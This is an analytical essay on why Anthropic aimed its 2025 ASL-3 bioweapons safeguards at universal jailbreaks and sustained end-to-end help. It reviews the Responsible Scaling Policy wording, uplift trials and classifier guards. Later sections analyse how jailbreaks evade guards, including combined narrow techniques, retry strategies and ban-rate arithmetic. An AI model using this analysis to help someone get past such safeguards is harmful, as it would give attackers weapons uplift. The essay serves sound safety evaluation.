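# Why Anthropic aimed its bioweapons safeguards at universal jailbreaks and end-to-end workflows

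## What the ASL-3 standard asked for and how Anthropic read it

In May 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, released Claude Opus 4 with new protections meant to stop people from using it to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The protections were deliberately narrow. They targeted techniques that would give an attacker dependable help through a whole weapons project, and Anthropic accepted that a determined user might still get an occasional harmful answer from the model. Whether that aim was reasonable depends partly on what the company had promised.

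The promise is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary public commitment that dates from September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force when Opus 4 came out. Under it, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk below "acceptable levels". A Capability Threshold is a level of ability that Anthropic sets in advance, and a model that reaches it must have a matching set of Required Safeguards. The safeguards come in numbered tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each tier has a Deployment Standard, which covers what people can do with a model, and a Security Standard, which covers theft of the model's weights (the numbers someone would need to run a private copy).

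A model crosses the relevant threshold, CBRN-3, when it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. Anthropic cared about this level because such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to do that kind of damage, and there was no clear reason to expect defenses to improve in step. A higher threshold, CBRN-4, concerns state programs with expert teams, so the ASL-3 safeguards have to stop relative novices. By 2026 the corresponding threshold covered only chemical and biological weapons and was called CB-1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats that model as having reached it.

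### Refusals, jailbreaks and classifier guards

Before Opus 4, every Claude model ran under ASL-2. The main protection against misuse at that level is refusal training, in which developers train the model itself to turn down dangerous requests. Users can often get around this training with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In 2025, people could find jailbreaks that worked on most models through an ordinary internet search. Some were universal, meaning roughly that one technique worked across most harmful questions in a field. Companies look for such weaknesses by red-teaming, which means authorizing people to attack a system to measure and improve its defenses.

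ASL-3 added a second line of defense outside the model. A classifier guard is a separate AI model that reads the user's messages and the main model's output in real time and blocks the exchange if it looks harmful. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company built its guards. Staff first wrote a document, which they called a constitution, that sorted uses of the model into prohibited ones, clearly permissible ones, and ones that might be legitimate but also bear on weapons work. They then generated artificial examples of each kind and trained the guards on them, hence the name Constitutional Classifiers. An attacker now has to find a prompt that gets past both the model's own refusals and the guard. At launch the guards covered only biological weapons, although the threshold includes four kinds of weapon.

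### The precautionary release

Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's most recent model before Opus 4, was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold to be released under ASL-2. But it had improved on some of the test tasks used as proxies for biological weapons work, and Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next most advanced model whether or not it had established that the model needed them. Anthropic wanted to have the protections ready before they became mandatory and to start learning from running them.

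Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of these proxy tasks, and some outside red-teamers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic could neither confirm nor rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from the same generation, improved more modestly and stayed under ASL-2.

Anthropic called the release precautionary, which is accurate but a little generous to itself, since only doing the engineering early was voluntary. Under the RSP, if the company cannot show that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold, it must treat the model as having passed it, so ASL-3 was the default once the test results were ambiguous. Anthropic said at launch that it could remove the protections if further testing cleared the model, but its February 2026 *Risk Report* still lists Sonnet 4 as the most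 capable model with ASL-2 protections alone.

### The target and its seven criteria

The ASL-3 Deployment Standard requires Anthropic's measures to make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". It sets out what Anthropic has to show in seven criteria.

| Criterion | What Anthropic had to show | What it offered in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modeling | A compelling case that it had sufficiently mapped the threats and the routes to catastrophic misuse | Consultations with weapons and biosecurity experts; details kept internal |
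| Defense in depth | Several layers, each able to catch what slipped past the one before | Refusal training, classifier guards, slower offline monitoring, a bug bounty, threat intelligence |
| Red-teaming | That realistic attackers are highly unlikely to consistently elicit information that greatly raises their ability to cause catastrophe | Attacks on earlier classifiers and on pre-release versions |
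| Rapid remediation | That it finds and fixes breaches before they meaningfully help an adversary | Retraining the guards on variations of known jailbreaks |
| Monitoring | Evidence, specified in advance, of what acceptable operation looks like, and a schedule for reviewing it | A list of conditions to watch and a reassessment at least once a year |
| Trusted users | Rules for giving vetted users a less restricted model, with other controls making up the difference | Manual vetting and continued monitoring |
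| Third-party environments | That the other criteria hold when a partner company hosts the model | The same guards and access rules on every platform; documentation kept internal |

The red-teaming criterion matters most in defining success, and nearly every phrase in it narrows the test. It covers whether attackers with "realistic access levels and resources" can "consistently elicit" information that "greatly" increases their ability to cause catastrophic harm, compared with "other available tools". A company could therefore pass even if its model occasionally revealed an isolated harmful fact.

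In a footnote to the criterion, Anthropic leaves open how many hours the red-teamers should get and what result would count as failing, because a sensible threshold depends on how quickly the company can notice and repair a jailbreak. Anthropic also acknowledges there that the tests might be impossible to pass if it released a model's weights or let untrusted users retrain the model without moderation.

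The words "universal" and "end-to-end" do not appear in the target or the criteria. The standard's "persistent attempts" also differ from the persistent help that Anthropic later treated as the main danger. Someone who spent a month trying to get a single good plan would be making a persistent attempt at misuse, but one that involved very little sustained help. Anthropic's focus on sustained help rests on a separate premise about how novices would build weapons.

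### How the wording moved between 2023 and 2026

The 2023 language sounds stricter. In announcing the first RSP, Anthropic undertook not to deploy ASL-3 models that showed "any meaningful catastrophic misuse risk" when world-class red-teamers attacked them, and it stressed that this went further than a promise to hold red-teaming exercises. "Catastrophic" set a high bar even then. Anthropic (2023) defined it as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. So the company never undertook to block every harmful answer. Still, "any meaningful" risk is a lower tripwire than consistent elicitation of information that greatly helps, and world-class testers are harder to withstand than attackers with realistic resources. (This compares a one-line summary in an announcement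 with a formal criterion, so it would be unwise to lean on it too hard.)

Anthropic probably did not relax the wording to release Opus 4. The "consistently elicit" language must date back at least to the RSP version of October 2024, seven months before the launch, because Anthropic's version history describes the two revisions of spring 2025 as minor, and neither concerned the deployment criteria. Also in October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for its ASL-3 safeguards, which already included access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring and a rapid response to jailbreaks.

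Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has amended it several times since. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8, 2026. It calls on developers to make a strong argument that their models, whether used or stolen, will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This will probably require limits on what models do, or quick detection of misuse, together with a strong case that the measures are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". The 2025 criterion did not include the word "sustainably", and adding it makes explicit something close to how Anthropic had already read the older text.

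That sentence, however, belongs to a column of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic declines to commit to following alone. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the world may become less safe. Anthropic itself plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, with guards at least as robust as its initial Constitutional Classifiers. It also expects to keep meeting the industry-wide criteria, but offers no guarantee against attackers who adapt. The 2025 protections are in practice the minimum for later ones, so how Anthropic interpreted its target in 2025 still matters.

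### What Anthropic took "robust" to mean

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges at the outset that the target allows more than one reasonable interpretation. It then explains why the company did not set a numerical goal. Nobody has established empirically how much AI helps individuals toward CBRN weapons, and there are no solid real-world statistics from which to calculate the risk. A goal such as "cut the expected deaths by 90%" would therefore have had no empirical basis.

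Anthropic adopted a qualitative reading instead. It would identify "the most salient and high-likelihood paths" by which AI could help individuals obtain and deploy CBRN weapons, and it would put "significant obstacles" in those paths. Anthropic defended this reading on the grounds that, when it made the commitment, universal jailbreaks were widely accessible and almost anyone could use them. It described the standard as a pledge to solve that technical problem, because easy jailbreaks were by far the clearest route to catastrophic misuse. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone who developed the idea of such policies with the evaluation group METR in 2023, is consistent with this account. It gives the first goal as creating "forcing functions" to make developers work urgently on mitigations. However, Anthropic gave this account of its intent after the fact, and the criteria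 themselves do not mention universal jailbreaks.

In a footnote, Anthropic says it counts only the harm that highly capable AI adds, relative to a world where attackers had the sorts of tools available in 2023. The year matters because the red-teaming criterion compares a model with "other available tools", which by 2025 included rival companies' chatbots. Under a literal reading, a company could excuse a dangerous model on the ground that a competitor's was just as dangerous. The 2023 baseline rules out that excuse, so on this point Anthropic read its own text more strictly than it had to. The launch announcement uses a slightly different baseline, comparing against what is possible without large language models at all.

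Anthropic's reading of the standard also set the scope of the new measures. The announcement said they focused on preventing help with "extended, end-to-end CBRN workflows", the chain of steps from planning to use. It said they did not aim to address dangers unrelated to CBRN, defend against jailbreaks that are not universal, or withhold single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of a known nerve agent.

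### The stricter readings it turned down

Anthropic considered two stricter interpretations. The first would require it to guard against any path to harm, including unlikely paths that are much harder to block. The second would require its safeguards to be 100% effective against the threats it had identified. Anthropic rejected both partly because the RSP doesn't state that the standard is that strict, and its provisions on remediation and monitoring are based on the expectation that attackers will sometimes test the defenses. Its other reason was that the policy calls for "proportional" and "iterative" risk governance, which would be hard to reconcile with extraordinarily restrictive measures whose drawbacks outweigh their benefits.

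The standard clearly did not require perfect effectiveness, because a standard that requires a company to find and fix jailbreaks promptly cannot also require that there never be any. The text gives weaker support for the view that safeguards need not cover every path. The threat-modeling criterion requires a "sufficiently" complete map of the ways an adversary could catastrophically misuse the system, which suggests breadth, though mapping a route is different from blocking it. The defense-in-depth criterion gives "a high overall recall rate" as an example, recall being the share of harmful requests that a filter catches. Recall measures coverage and treats a request that belongs to a long project the same as one that stands alone.

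In the RSP's introduction, Anthropic explained proportionality mainly as reserving the most stringent safeguards for the models that pose the most risk. It said less about how to divide effort among the different ways of misusing one model, so the appeal to proportionality needs some care. A plainer sentence elsewhere in the policy gives better support. It describes Deployment Standards as striking a balance between beneficial use and the risk of catastrophic misuse, which is hard to reconcile with requiring protection no matter how much beneficial use is lost.

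Both rejected readings are extreme, and showing that the standard does not require perfection does not rule out demanding readings that fall short of it. One could, for example, ask for strong but fallible protection against every *plausible* route to serious uplift (help beyond what a person would get from other tools), including short exchanges. Anthropic did not argue against an intermediate reading of this kind. Its interpretation also uses the phrase "significant obstacles", which is not equivalent to "highly unlikely", the phrase in the red-teaming criterion. The criterion concerns how often attackers get through, while an obstacle can be significant and still fail to stop a patient attacker. Anthropic's reading is consistent with the text, and "consistently elicit" favors it, but the text leaves room for other readings.

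Anthropic wrote the commitment, chose among its possible meanings, and concluded that its own safeguards met it. It did so openly. It had committed in the RSP to releasing key materials about how it evaluates and deploys its models, with sensitive details removed, and its published report includes the reasoning as well as the result. But a company with a product to launch has an obvious interest in choosing a reading it can satisfy. Anthropic partly acknowledges this problem in its 2026 policy, where it notes that one actor's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, recommends that third parties judge developers' safety arguments, and provides for outside review of its own risk reports.

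The whole argument depends on which paths to a weapon are likely. In 2025 this was the part that most needed an outside check, and it was also the hardest to check, because Anthropic withheld its specific threat models on the ground that publishing them might encourage someone to try to make a weapon. Anthropic did name some of the experts it had consulted, including the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, and summarized what it took from them.

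## Why sustained help is treated as the danger

Anthropic's first premise, in its May 2025 safeguards report, is that a non-expert would need "substantial and persistent guidance" to complete the most worrying weapons projects. It expects these projects to take weeks to months and a non-expert to need dozens of queries over that period. If this is right, a safeguard can be largely effective by making help unreliable, because one good answer followed by a week of refusals would not help a beginner much.

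The premise rests on the nature of the work, which Anthropic describes in its launch report as knowledge-intensive, skill-intensive and prone to failure, often with one or more bottlenecks (steps hard enough to hold up the whole project). These features do not all support the premise equally. A model could in principle provide the knowledge all at once, as a textbook does. Frequent failure is a better reason to expect repeated questions, since nobody can predict what will go wrong, and a beginner who gets a strange result has to ask again. A chatbot can coach a skill but can't supply it. A bottleneck arguably weakens the premise, because if one step is holding a person back, one good answer about it might be enough.

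Anthropic took this description from its consultations with Deloitte, SecureBio and others, including a meeting with a broader set of experts organized by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. According to Anthropic, these experts stressed that AI could add to the risk mostly by helping with long processes that require repeated interactions. Anthropic keeps the specifics internal and says its public summary is not a full defense of its threat models. Outsiders can therefore check whether the argument is consistent, but not whether it applies to any actual weapon.

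Anthropic's contrasting example, the formula of a nerve agent, is an easy case because knowing the formula gets nobody past the hard steps. (The safeguards often block requests for it anyway, although Anthropic did not design them to.) A harder case would be a short answer that is difficult to find elsewhere and clears up the step where most people fail. Anthropic's example doesn't resolve that case.

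### A chain of steps

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a project has ten independent steps that must all succeed, and a novice has a 50% chance at each. The novice's chance of finishing is about 0.1%. A perfect answer that makes one step certain doubles that to about 0.2%, which is still very low. Help that raises the chance of success at every step to 80% raises the chance of finishing to about 11%, roughly a hundred times the original figure. On these numbers, Anthropic is right to worry mostly about help that continues through the whole project.

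The result depends on the steps being about equally hard, though. Suppose instead that nine of them succeed 90% of the time and one succeeds only 5% of the time. The novice's chance of finishing is then about 2%. Raising the weak step alone to 50% would increase that chance tenfold, to about 19%. Making the other nine steps perfect, which might take a great deal of help, would increase it only to 5%.

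The chance of finishing is the product of the chances at each step. Raising the chance at one step from p to q therefore multiplies the total by q/p, so making a step certain doubles the total if that step was at 50% and multiplies it by twenty if it was at 5%. A single answer therefore helps a lot only if someone would almost certainly fail at a particular step without it, and only if an answer can fix the problem. If the weak step is obtaining a controlled material or having steady hands, a conversation with a chatbot probably won't take it from 5% to 50%. More skilled attackers are more likely to have only one or two weak steps left, so experts need separate treatment.

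Real projects also allow second attempts. With three tries at each step and no AI, the novice with even odds has an 87.5% chance of getting through any one step and a 26% chance of finishing. But this assumes that the novice notices each failure, has some idea of what to change, and has the time and materials to try again. An adviser who is always available would be most useful for working out what went wrong, which supports Anthropic's view. Retrying helps much less at a true bottleneck, where three tries at a step with a 5% chance of success work only 14% of the time.

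This arithmetic doesn't show which picture is closer to a real weapons project. The public evidence comes from a few trials that measured how much AI helps people with related work.

### Plans written with an unrestricted model

In a typical uplift trial, some people get the model, others get only the internet, and graders compare their work. Anthropic usually runs its trials with a helpful-only model, a version without safeguards, because it wants to know what an attacker would gain by getting past them. (It has also run a small trial with a jailbroken model, which bears more on how good jailbreaks are.)

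Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report summarizes the results of a trial that the company ran on the Claude 4 models. Participants had two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group scored 25%. People using Opus 4 scored 63%, give or take 13 points, which is 2.53 times the control score. People using Sonnet 4 scored 42%, give or take 11 points, or 1.70 times the control score. The ASL-3 threshold on this test was 2.8 times the control score, or about 70%. That is within the margin around the Opus 4 result but well outside the margin for Sonnet 4, which helps explain why Anthropic felt able to clear Sonnet 4 but not Opus 4.

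These figures compare the quality of documents, so a score two and a half times as high doesn't mean that anyone became two and a half times as likely to succeed. Every participant who used Opus 4 had an unrestricted model for two full days and still made critical failures, errors serious enough that the plan would have failed if someone had followed it exactly. Those errors matter more to the premise than the scores do, because anyone using such a plan would have to discover the mistakes while working and would probably want more help to fix them.

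Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also questioned Opus 4 at length over three days. They found substantially increased risk in certain parts of the route to a weapon, along with critical errors that would stop many real attackers. Such uneven help could leave an attacker stuck, or it could get them past the one step they couldn't manage alone. Deloitte had also helped Anthropic develop its threat models, so its findings are better evidence about Opus 4 than about whether those threat models are right.

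Anthropic did not repeat the two-day trial on Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026. It keeps the expensive trials for weaker models, for which it must decide whether ASL-2 is enough, and assumes that any model as capable as Opus 4 needs ASL-3. But in April 2026 it published a related trial in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to make generally available. Biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a difficult but already published virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

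The twelve people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures per protocol, and their best protocol had two. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. Ten people using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, and ten using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 under somewhat different conditions, so the numbers are noisy. No participant produced a complete protocol. Anthropic added that there is a large gap between writing even a perfect protocol and carrying it out, since the work is difficult for experts too.

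Anthropic also had Mythos Preview attempt the task five times as an agent, with tools but no human partner. It averaged 4.0 critical failures, doing about as well as the biologists who used the same model. "Dozens of queries" was a sensible measure of help when each query got one answer, but a single instruction to an agent can now start hours of searching, drafting and checking. An attacker might therefore get as much help from a very short exchange as once took a long consultation.

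Anthropic's trials also can't easily test the premise, because Anthropic designed them around it. In the same system card, Anthropic says that it mainly studies whether models can assist people through long, multi-step tasks, rather than answer single prompts. That is a reasonable way to look for the danger it expects, but it reveals little about what a short exchange could do. None of these trials tested the premise directly by comparing how far one group of novices got with an hour of access to the model and how far another group got with access throughout.

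A larger study by researchers outside Anthropic comes a little closer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 biology novices difficult questions and coding problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the most involved. Access to several leading models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. (The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is an odds ratio, and the plain ratio is about 3.5.) The novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four test sets that allowed the comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models kept their ordinary safeguards, but about 90% of the participants using the models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

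On most of the tests, the group with AI kept improving over time, while the control group hardly improved. Continued use therefore seems to help, at least over a period of hours. The exception was a long virology task, where the AI group scored slightly lower than the control group (0.53 against 0.58). Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because everyone had received the key research paper at the start. If they are right, much of the help AI could have given on that task was in finding the right source, which doesn't take weeks. The result is weak, because some participants' instructions were incomplete and the models sometimes refused, but it fits the bottleneck view better than the sustained-help view.

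### Eight weeks in a laboratory

All of that work took place on paper or on a screen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in a laboratory, with 153 people who had little or no lab experience. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Roughly half had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers off. Participants received an objective for each task, an equipped laboratory and a list of supplies that included irrelevant ones, but nobody taught them the methods. The tasks used a benign virus, but together they modeled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

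Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), where the difference fell just short of statistical significance. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The best guess is a modest benefit, but the data are also compatible with no benefit or a fairly large one.

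The trial was less informative than its size suggests. Hong and colleagues designed it assuming that about 19% of participants would finish without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

An uplift of 1.42 also isn't obviously small. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, writes that an uplift of that size doesn't worry him much, because AI will speed up almost all intellectual work. He would worry about something like a tenfold acceleration, or about people becoming able to do what they otherwise couldn't. But the 1.42 is a ratio of success rates on one task, and success rates multiply across successive steps. The same gain at each of ten steps, if they were all hard enough to leave room for it, would make finishing more than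 thirty times as likely. This is the best argument for worrying about sustained help even when each piece of help is modest. Hong and colleagues did not observe such compounding. Their estimate for the whole core sequence was 1.32, slightly lower than for a typical task, but they could hardly have detected compounding with only nine finishers in total.

If sustained help is what matters, people who used the models more should have done better. Hong and colleagues checked this for cell culture, the task with enough successes to analyze, and found no significant relationship. This is only weak evidence against Anthropic's view, because the estimate was in the expected direction and people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

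### The importance of tacit knowledge

Much of the disagreement about these results is about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing or watching and that is hard to write down. In biology it includes keeping cells free of contamination and judging their health by eye. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if some of this knowledge is easier to see than to read about. But more than half of the people without AI managed the cell culture task, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. And AI users struggled to assemble DNA partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents, which better models could fix without teaching any tacit knowledge.

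Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that experts disagree about how important tacit knowledge is. Its assumption that a written plan won't take a novice far is probably most secure if tacit knowledge matters a great deal, but then AI advice of any length probably adds less risk, and the safeguards are less needed. If tacit knowledge matters little, AI is more dangerous, but a good plan is also more useful without any follow-up, which weakens the assumption.

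Some researchers think the remaining barriers are already low. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published by the research organization RAND, concludes that existing models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. Brent and McKelvey support better tests, built around the key elements such a project needs to succeed, but think broader interventions may still be necessary. They disagree with more cautious readings about how high the risk is, but they don't contradict Anthropic about duration, because guiding someone through a project is a form of sustained help.

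Grading a plan can show whether a model helps someone gather and organize the necessary knowledge without fatal mistakes, but not whether that person could carry out the plan or would catch the mistakes along the way. A laboratory trial shows what people can do, but only with safe substitutes. Hong and colleagues also provided the laboratory, left out the step of acquiring materials, and split the work into separate tasks. They warn against treating their findings as a worst-case estimate for the most advanced models, and by late 2026 the models they tested were more than a year old. Anthropic treats one of its newer models, Claude Mythos 5, as having CB-1 capabilities.

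### The plan made in one sitting

The most important objection to the premise, which Anthropic raised in its 2025 report, is that a non-expert might use a model briefly to construct a very good plan and then spend months carrying it out alone. Anthropic wrote that it was "not in a position to have a confident view" on how likely this was, but argued that someone with weeks or months to spend would be far more likely to benefit from continuing advice than from a short interaction. It therefore "provisionally excluded" threats without sustained interaction from its primary analysis.

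That reply is plausible, but it only compares two kinds of help. An attacker who could choose would surely prefer sustained help to a short exchange. The safeguards are meant to remove that choice, though, and once they do, what matters is how much a short exchange is worth by itself, which the reply doesn't address. Anthropic's confidence also seems to vary within the report. Anthropic later acknowledges some uncertainty but calls its assumptions "highly likely to capture the bulk of the risk", which is hard to reconcile with having no confident view about the main alternative.

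Mowshowitz agrees that sustained interactions probably raise the risk more than one-time interactions do, but he argues that a one-time interaction could still provide substantial uplift. An attacker may face only one bottleneck, or a small fixed set of them, and a single interaction could then help a great deal, as in the nine-easy-steps example. He calls this only plausible and offers no evidence that real attackers are in this position. But Anthropic has published no evidence that they aren't, and its 2025 description of the work mentions bottlenecks.

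According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August 2026 report also cites the models' poor strategic judgment as a reason an attacker is unlikely to get much from a single interaction. More than a dozen experts examined Mythos Preview for Anthropic, and their findings give this argument some support. They found the model overconfident, prone to overcomplicated approaches, and bad at telling promising ideas from implausible ones. It also tended to elaborate on a user's flawed assumptions instead of challenging them, so a novice who asked such a model for a complete plan might well get one that was detailed but bad.

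Mowshowitz answers that this assumes the attacker's problem is strategic, when it could be tactical or a gap in specific knowledge. He seems right, because poor judgment would spoil a plan for the whole project but needn't spoil the answer to a narrow technical question. The same experts reported that Mythos Preview could compress weeks of reading across several fields into a single session, and several of them said it helped most where the user knew least, though one cautioned that people may not notice errors outside their own field. Anthropic's 2025 defense of the premise also relied mainly on the nature of weapons work, which changes slowly, while the defense based on poor judgment relies on a weakness of particular models that developers are trying to remove.

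Anthropic has changed its stated position very little. In February 2026, it repeated the estimate of dozens of queries over weeks or months, described the relevant biological processes as taking months, and again said that it had no confident view about the plan made in one session. It also gave the same reply as before. In April, Anthropic made a small change, writing that the processes it evaluates frequently have "many bottleneck steps", where the 2025 wording had been "one or more". Sustained help would matter more in a project with many bottlenecks, because fixing one would leave the others. But Anthropic did not explain the new wording, and it may not reflect any new finding.

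The 2025 and February 2026 reports also consider the possibility that an attacker needs only brief help. The classifier guards are meant to block all the uses of concern, including those that need little guidance, so they would still offer some protection. Anthropic adds that most jailbreaks appear to make the model's answers worse, often much worse, though in 2026 it noted that this rests on limited testing. In both reports, it concedes that it can be less sure of reducing the risk in this case. A guard that fails occasionally can still ruin a project that depends on dozens of good answers, but it offers much less protection against someone who needs only one.

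## What counts as a universal jailbreak

If a novice needs dozens of good answers over several weeks, a trick that gets one answer out of a model won't help them much. They need a technique that keeps working when the question changes and gives answers good enough to act on. This is Anthropic's second premise, and it follows fairly directly from the first. Anthropic calls such a technique a "highly effective universal jailbreak", and its 2025 safeguards were mainly an attempt to make these jailbreaks rare.

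*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic paper that had introduced the classifier guards a few months earlier, gave three conditions for a model to help a non-expert significantly. The person must get accurate information reliably, the model must help with the vast majority of the different questions that come up, and its answers must be detailed, correct and specific. A universal jailbreak satisfies all three, in effect giving the attacker a version of the model with no safeguards.

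Reliability matters because novices usually can't check scientific claims themselves. If three out of ten answers are wrong, an expert may spot the bad ones and still use the rest, while a novice doesn't know which to discard. A jailbreak that makes a model less accurate in ways that are hard to notice therefore hinders novices more than experts.

### The definition and its thresholds

A jailbreak is universal within a domain if the same strategy works on different questions across the uses that worry Anthropic. The domain can be small, so a technique that got the model to answer every question about biological weapons and nothing else would count. The jailbreak is highly effective if the answers stay nearly as specific, detailed, helpful and correct as those of the model without safeguards. Anthropic calls any loss in these qualities capability degradation.

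In the scenario Anthropic considers most likely, the jailbreak is also publicly known, meaning that someone could easily find it by searching the internet for a term like "jailbreak". Discovering a jailbreak takes a different skill from making a weapon, and the typical novice has neither, but a public jailbreak removes the need for the first. Anthropic treats discovering a jailbreak privately or buying one as separate, less likely routes to the same help.

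Anthropic describes universality and preserved capability as matters of degree, with more of either making a jailbreak more useful to an attacker. Its bug bounty paid from $1,500 to $26,000, depending on how good and how universal a jailbreak was. Anthropic also acknowledges that it is often unclear whether a jailbreak that makes answers slightly worse still counts as highly effective.

A test needs a cut-off, however. Sharma and colleagues had an unrestricted model answer each test question and listed the details its answers usually contained. They counted a jailbroken answer as a success if it scored at least half the unrestricted average. In a later public challenge, Anthropic set a separate pass mark for each question, ranging from about 42% to 91% of the unrestricted average. A finding that nobody has discovered a universal jailbreak therefore means that nobody has discovered one that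 meets the chosen cut-off.

The definitions are also a little vague about how many questions a jailbreak has to work on. Sharma and colleagues required "the vast majority", while Anthropic's summary four months later required only "the majority". The difference could be large in a project where every step matters, since a person with good answers for six steps out of ten is still stuck on four. Sharma and colleagues made a similar point with a simple model in which an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a project and otherwise got partial information. In that model, the safeguards could reduce the attacker's uplift by several orders of magnitude if the project had many steps. They presented the model only as an illustration, and like the earlier ten-step example, it assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard.

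### Narrow, degraded and combined jailbreaks

A technique that gets a model to answer only one question is not universal, and on Anthropic's premises it doesn't help an attacker much unless that question is the bottleneck. But whether a technique looks narrow depends on what the testers ask. Sharma and colleagues found that some questions were much harder to get answered than others, and they recommended testing with questions that a real attacker would need answered. Suppose a technique works on two questions out of ten, and a library can answer the other eight. The attacker can then get all ten answers. The right measure of breadth is the share of questions a technique works on, counting only those that an attacker needs the model to answer. Outsiders can't calculate that share for Anthropic's tests because the company keeps its threat models private.

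Some jailbreaks have the opposite problem. They get the model to answer nearly every question, but the answers are poor. Anthropic tested how much one jailbreak helped people who had technical backgrounds but no experience in biology. The 24 participants had up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring a virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unrestricted model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert red-teamer's jailbreak for them. The jailbreak group showed no statistically significant advantage over the internet group, even though it had an extra day because of technical problems. The group with the unrestricted model did significantly better than both.

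Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak severely degraded the model and warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would do the same. With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the early technical problems may have held the jailbreak group back. The trial is still fair evidence that a jailbreak can get past safeguards without getting useful help from the model.

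Anthropic measures degradation against what the same model could do without safeguards, but an attacker cares how good the answers are in absolute terms. A jailbreak that preserves half the ability of a very strong model could be more useful than a perfect jailbreak of a weak one, so a given percentage of degradation offers less protection as models improve.

The definition describes a single strategy that transfers across questions, so it excludes a collection of narrow techniques that together cover every question, though such a collection may be nearly as useful to an attacker. Sharma and colleagues allowed for this by pooling each red-teamer's successes, and even then nobody matched the unrestricted model's level of detail on more than six of the ten questions. They did not pool successes across red-teamers. At the looser standard of half the detail, at least four reports answered even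 the hardest question, so the participants as a group answered all ten, although Sharma and colleagues thought that many of the higher scores reflected weaknesses in the grading more than real help. Attackers who share their techniques could therefore do better than any one red-teamer's results suggest.

A collection of techniques is still harder to use than a universal jailbreak. Someone has to assemble it and work out which technique suits which question, and it may not help when an experiment fails in an unforeseen way. A universal jailbreak carries over to new questions, which make up most of troubleshooting. The comparison is less clear for defenders, who can close a universal jailbreak with one repair but may need many to close a collection.

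### Jailbreaks that work on some tries

Suppose an attacker needs answers to eight independent questions. A jailbreak that works half the time has a 0.4% chance of getting all eight in one pass, while one that works 95% of the time has a 66% chance. Reliability is therefore decisive for an attacker who gets only one try at each question.

But if the attacker can try each question five times, the 50% jailbreak will produce at least one answer to any given question 97% of the time, and answers to all eight 78% of the time. That is better than the 95% jailbreak does without retries. A guard that blocks half of all attempts therefore does little to stop a patient attacker, as long as failed attempts have no consequences.

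Retries help only if the failures are random. A technique with a 50% success rate might fail on half the tries at every question, or it might always fail on the same half of the questions. In the second case, the attacker would never get the missing answers, however many times they retried. The attacker also has to recognize a correct answer. Wrong answers are harder to spot than blocked replies, and a novice who gets five conflicting answers may be no better informed than one who gets a single answer. Sharma and colleagues told their red-teamers which answers had passed and let them resubmit once, but noted that real attackers wouldn't get such feedback.

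Failures also give the attacker away. At a 50% success rate, getting eight answers takes sixteen tries on average, and half of them are blocked requests that the provider can see. If each blocked try carries a 10% chance of a permanent ban and the attacker can otherwise keep trying, the chance of getting all eight answers is 47%. For two dozen questions, which is closer to what Anthropic thinks a novice needs, it is 10%. (With success rate *p* and ban rate *b*, the chance of getting each answer before a ban is *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*).)

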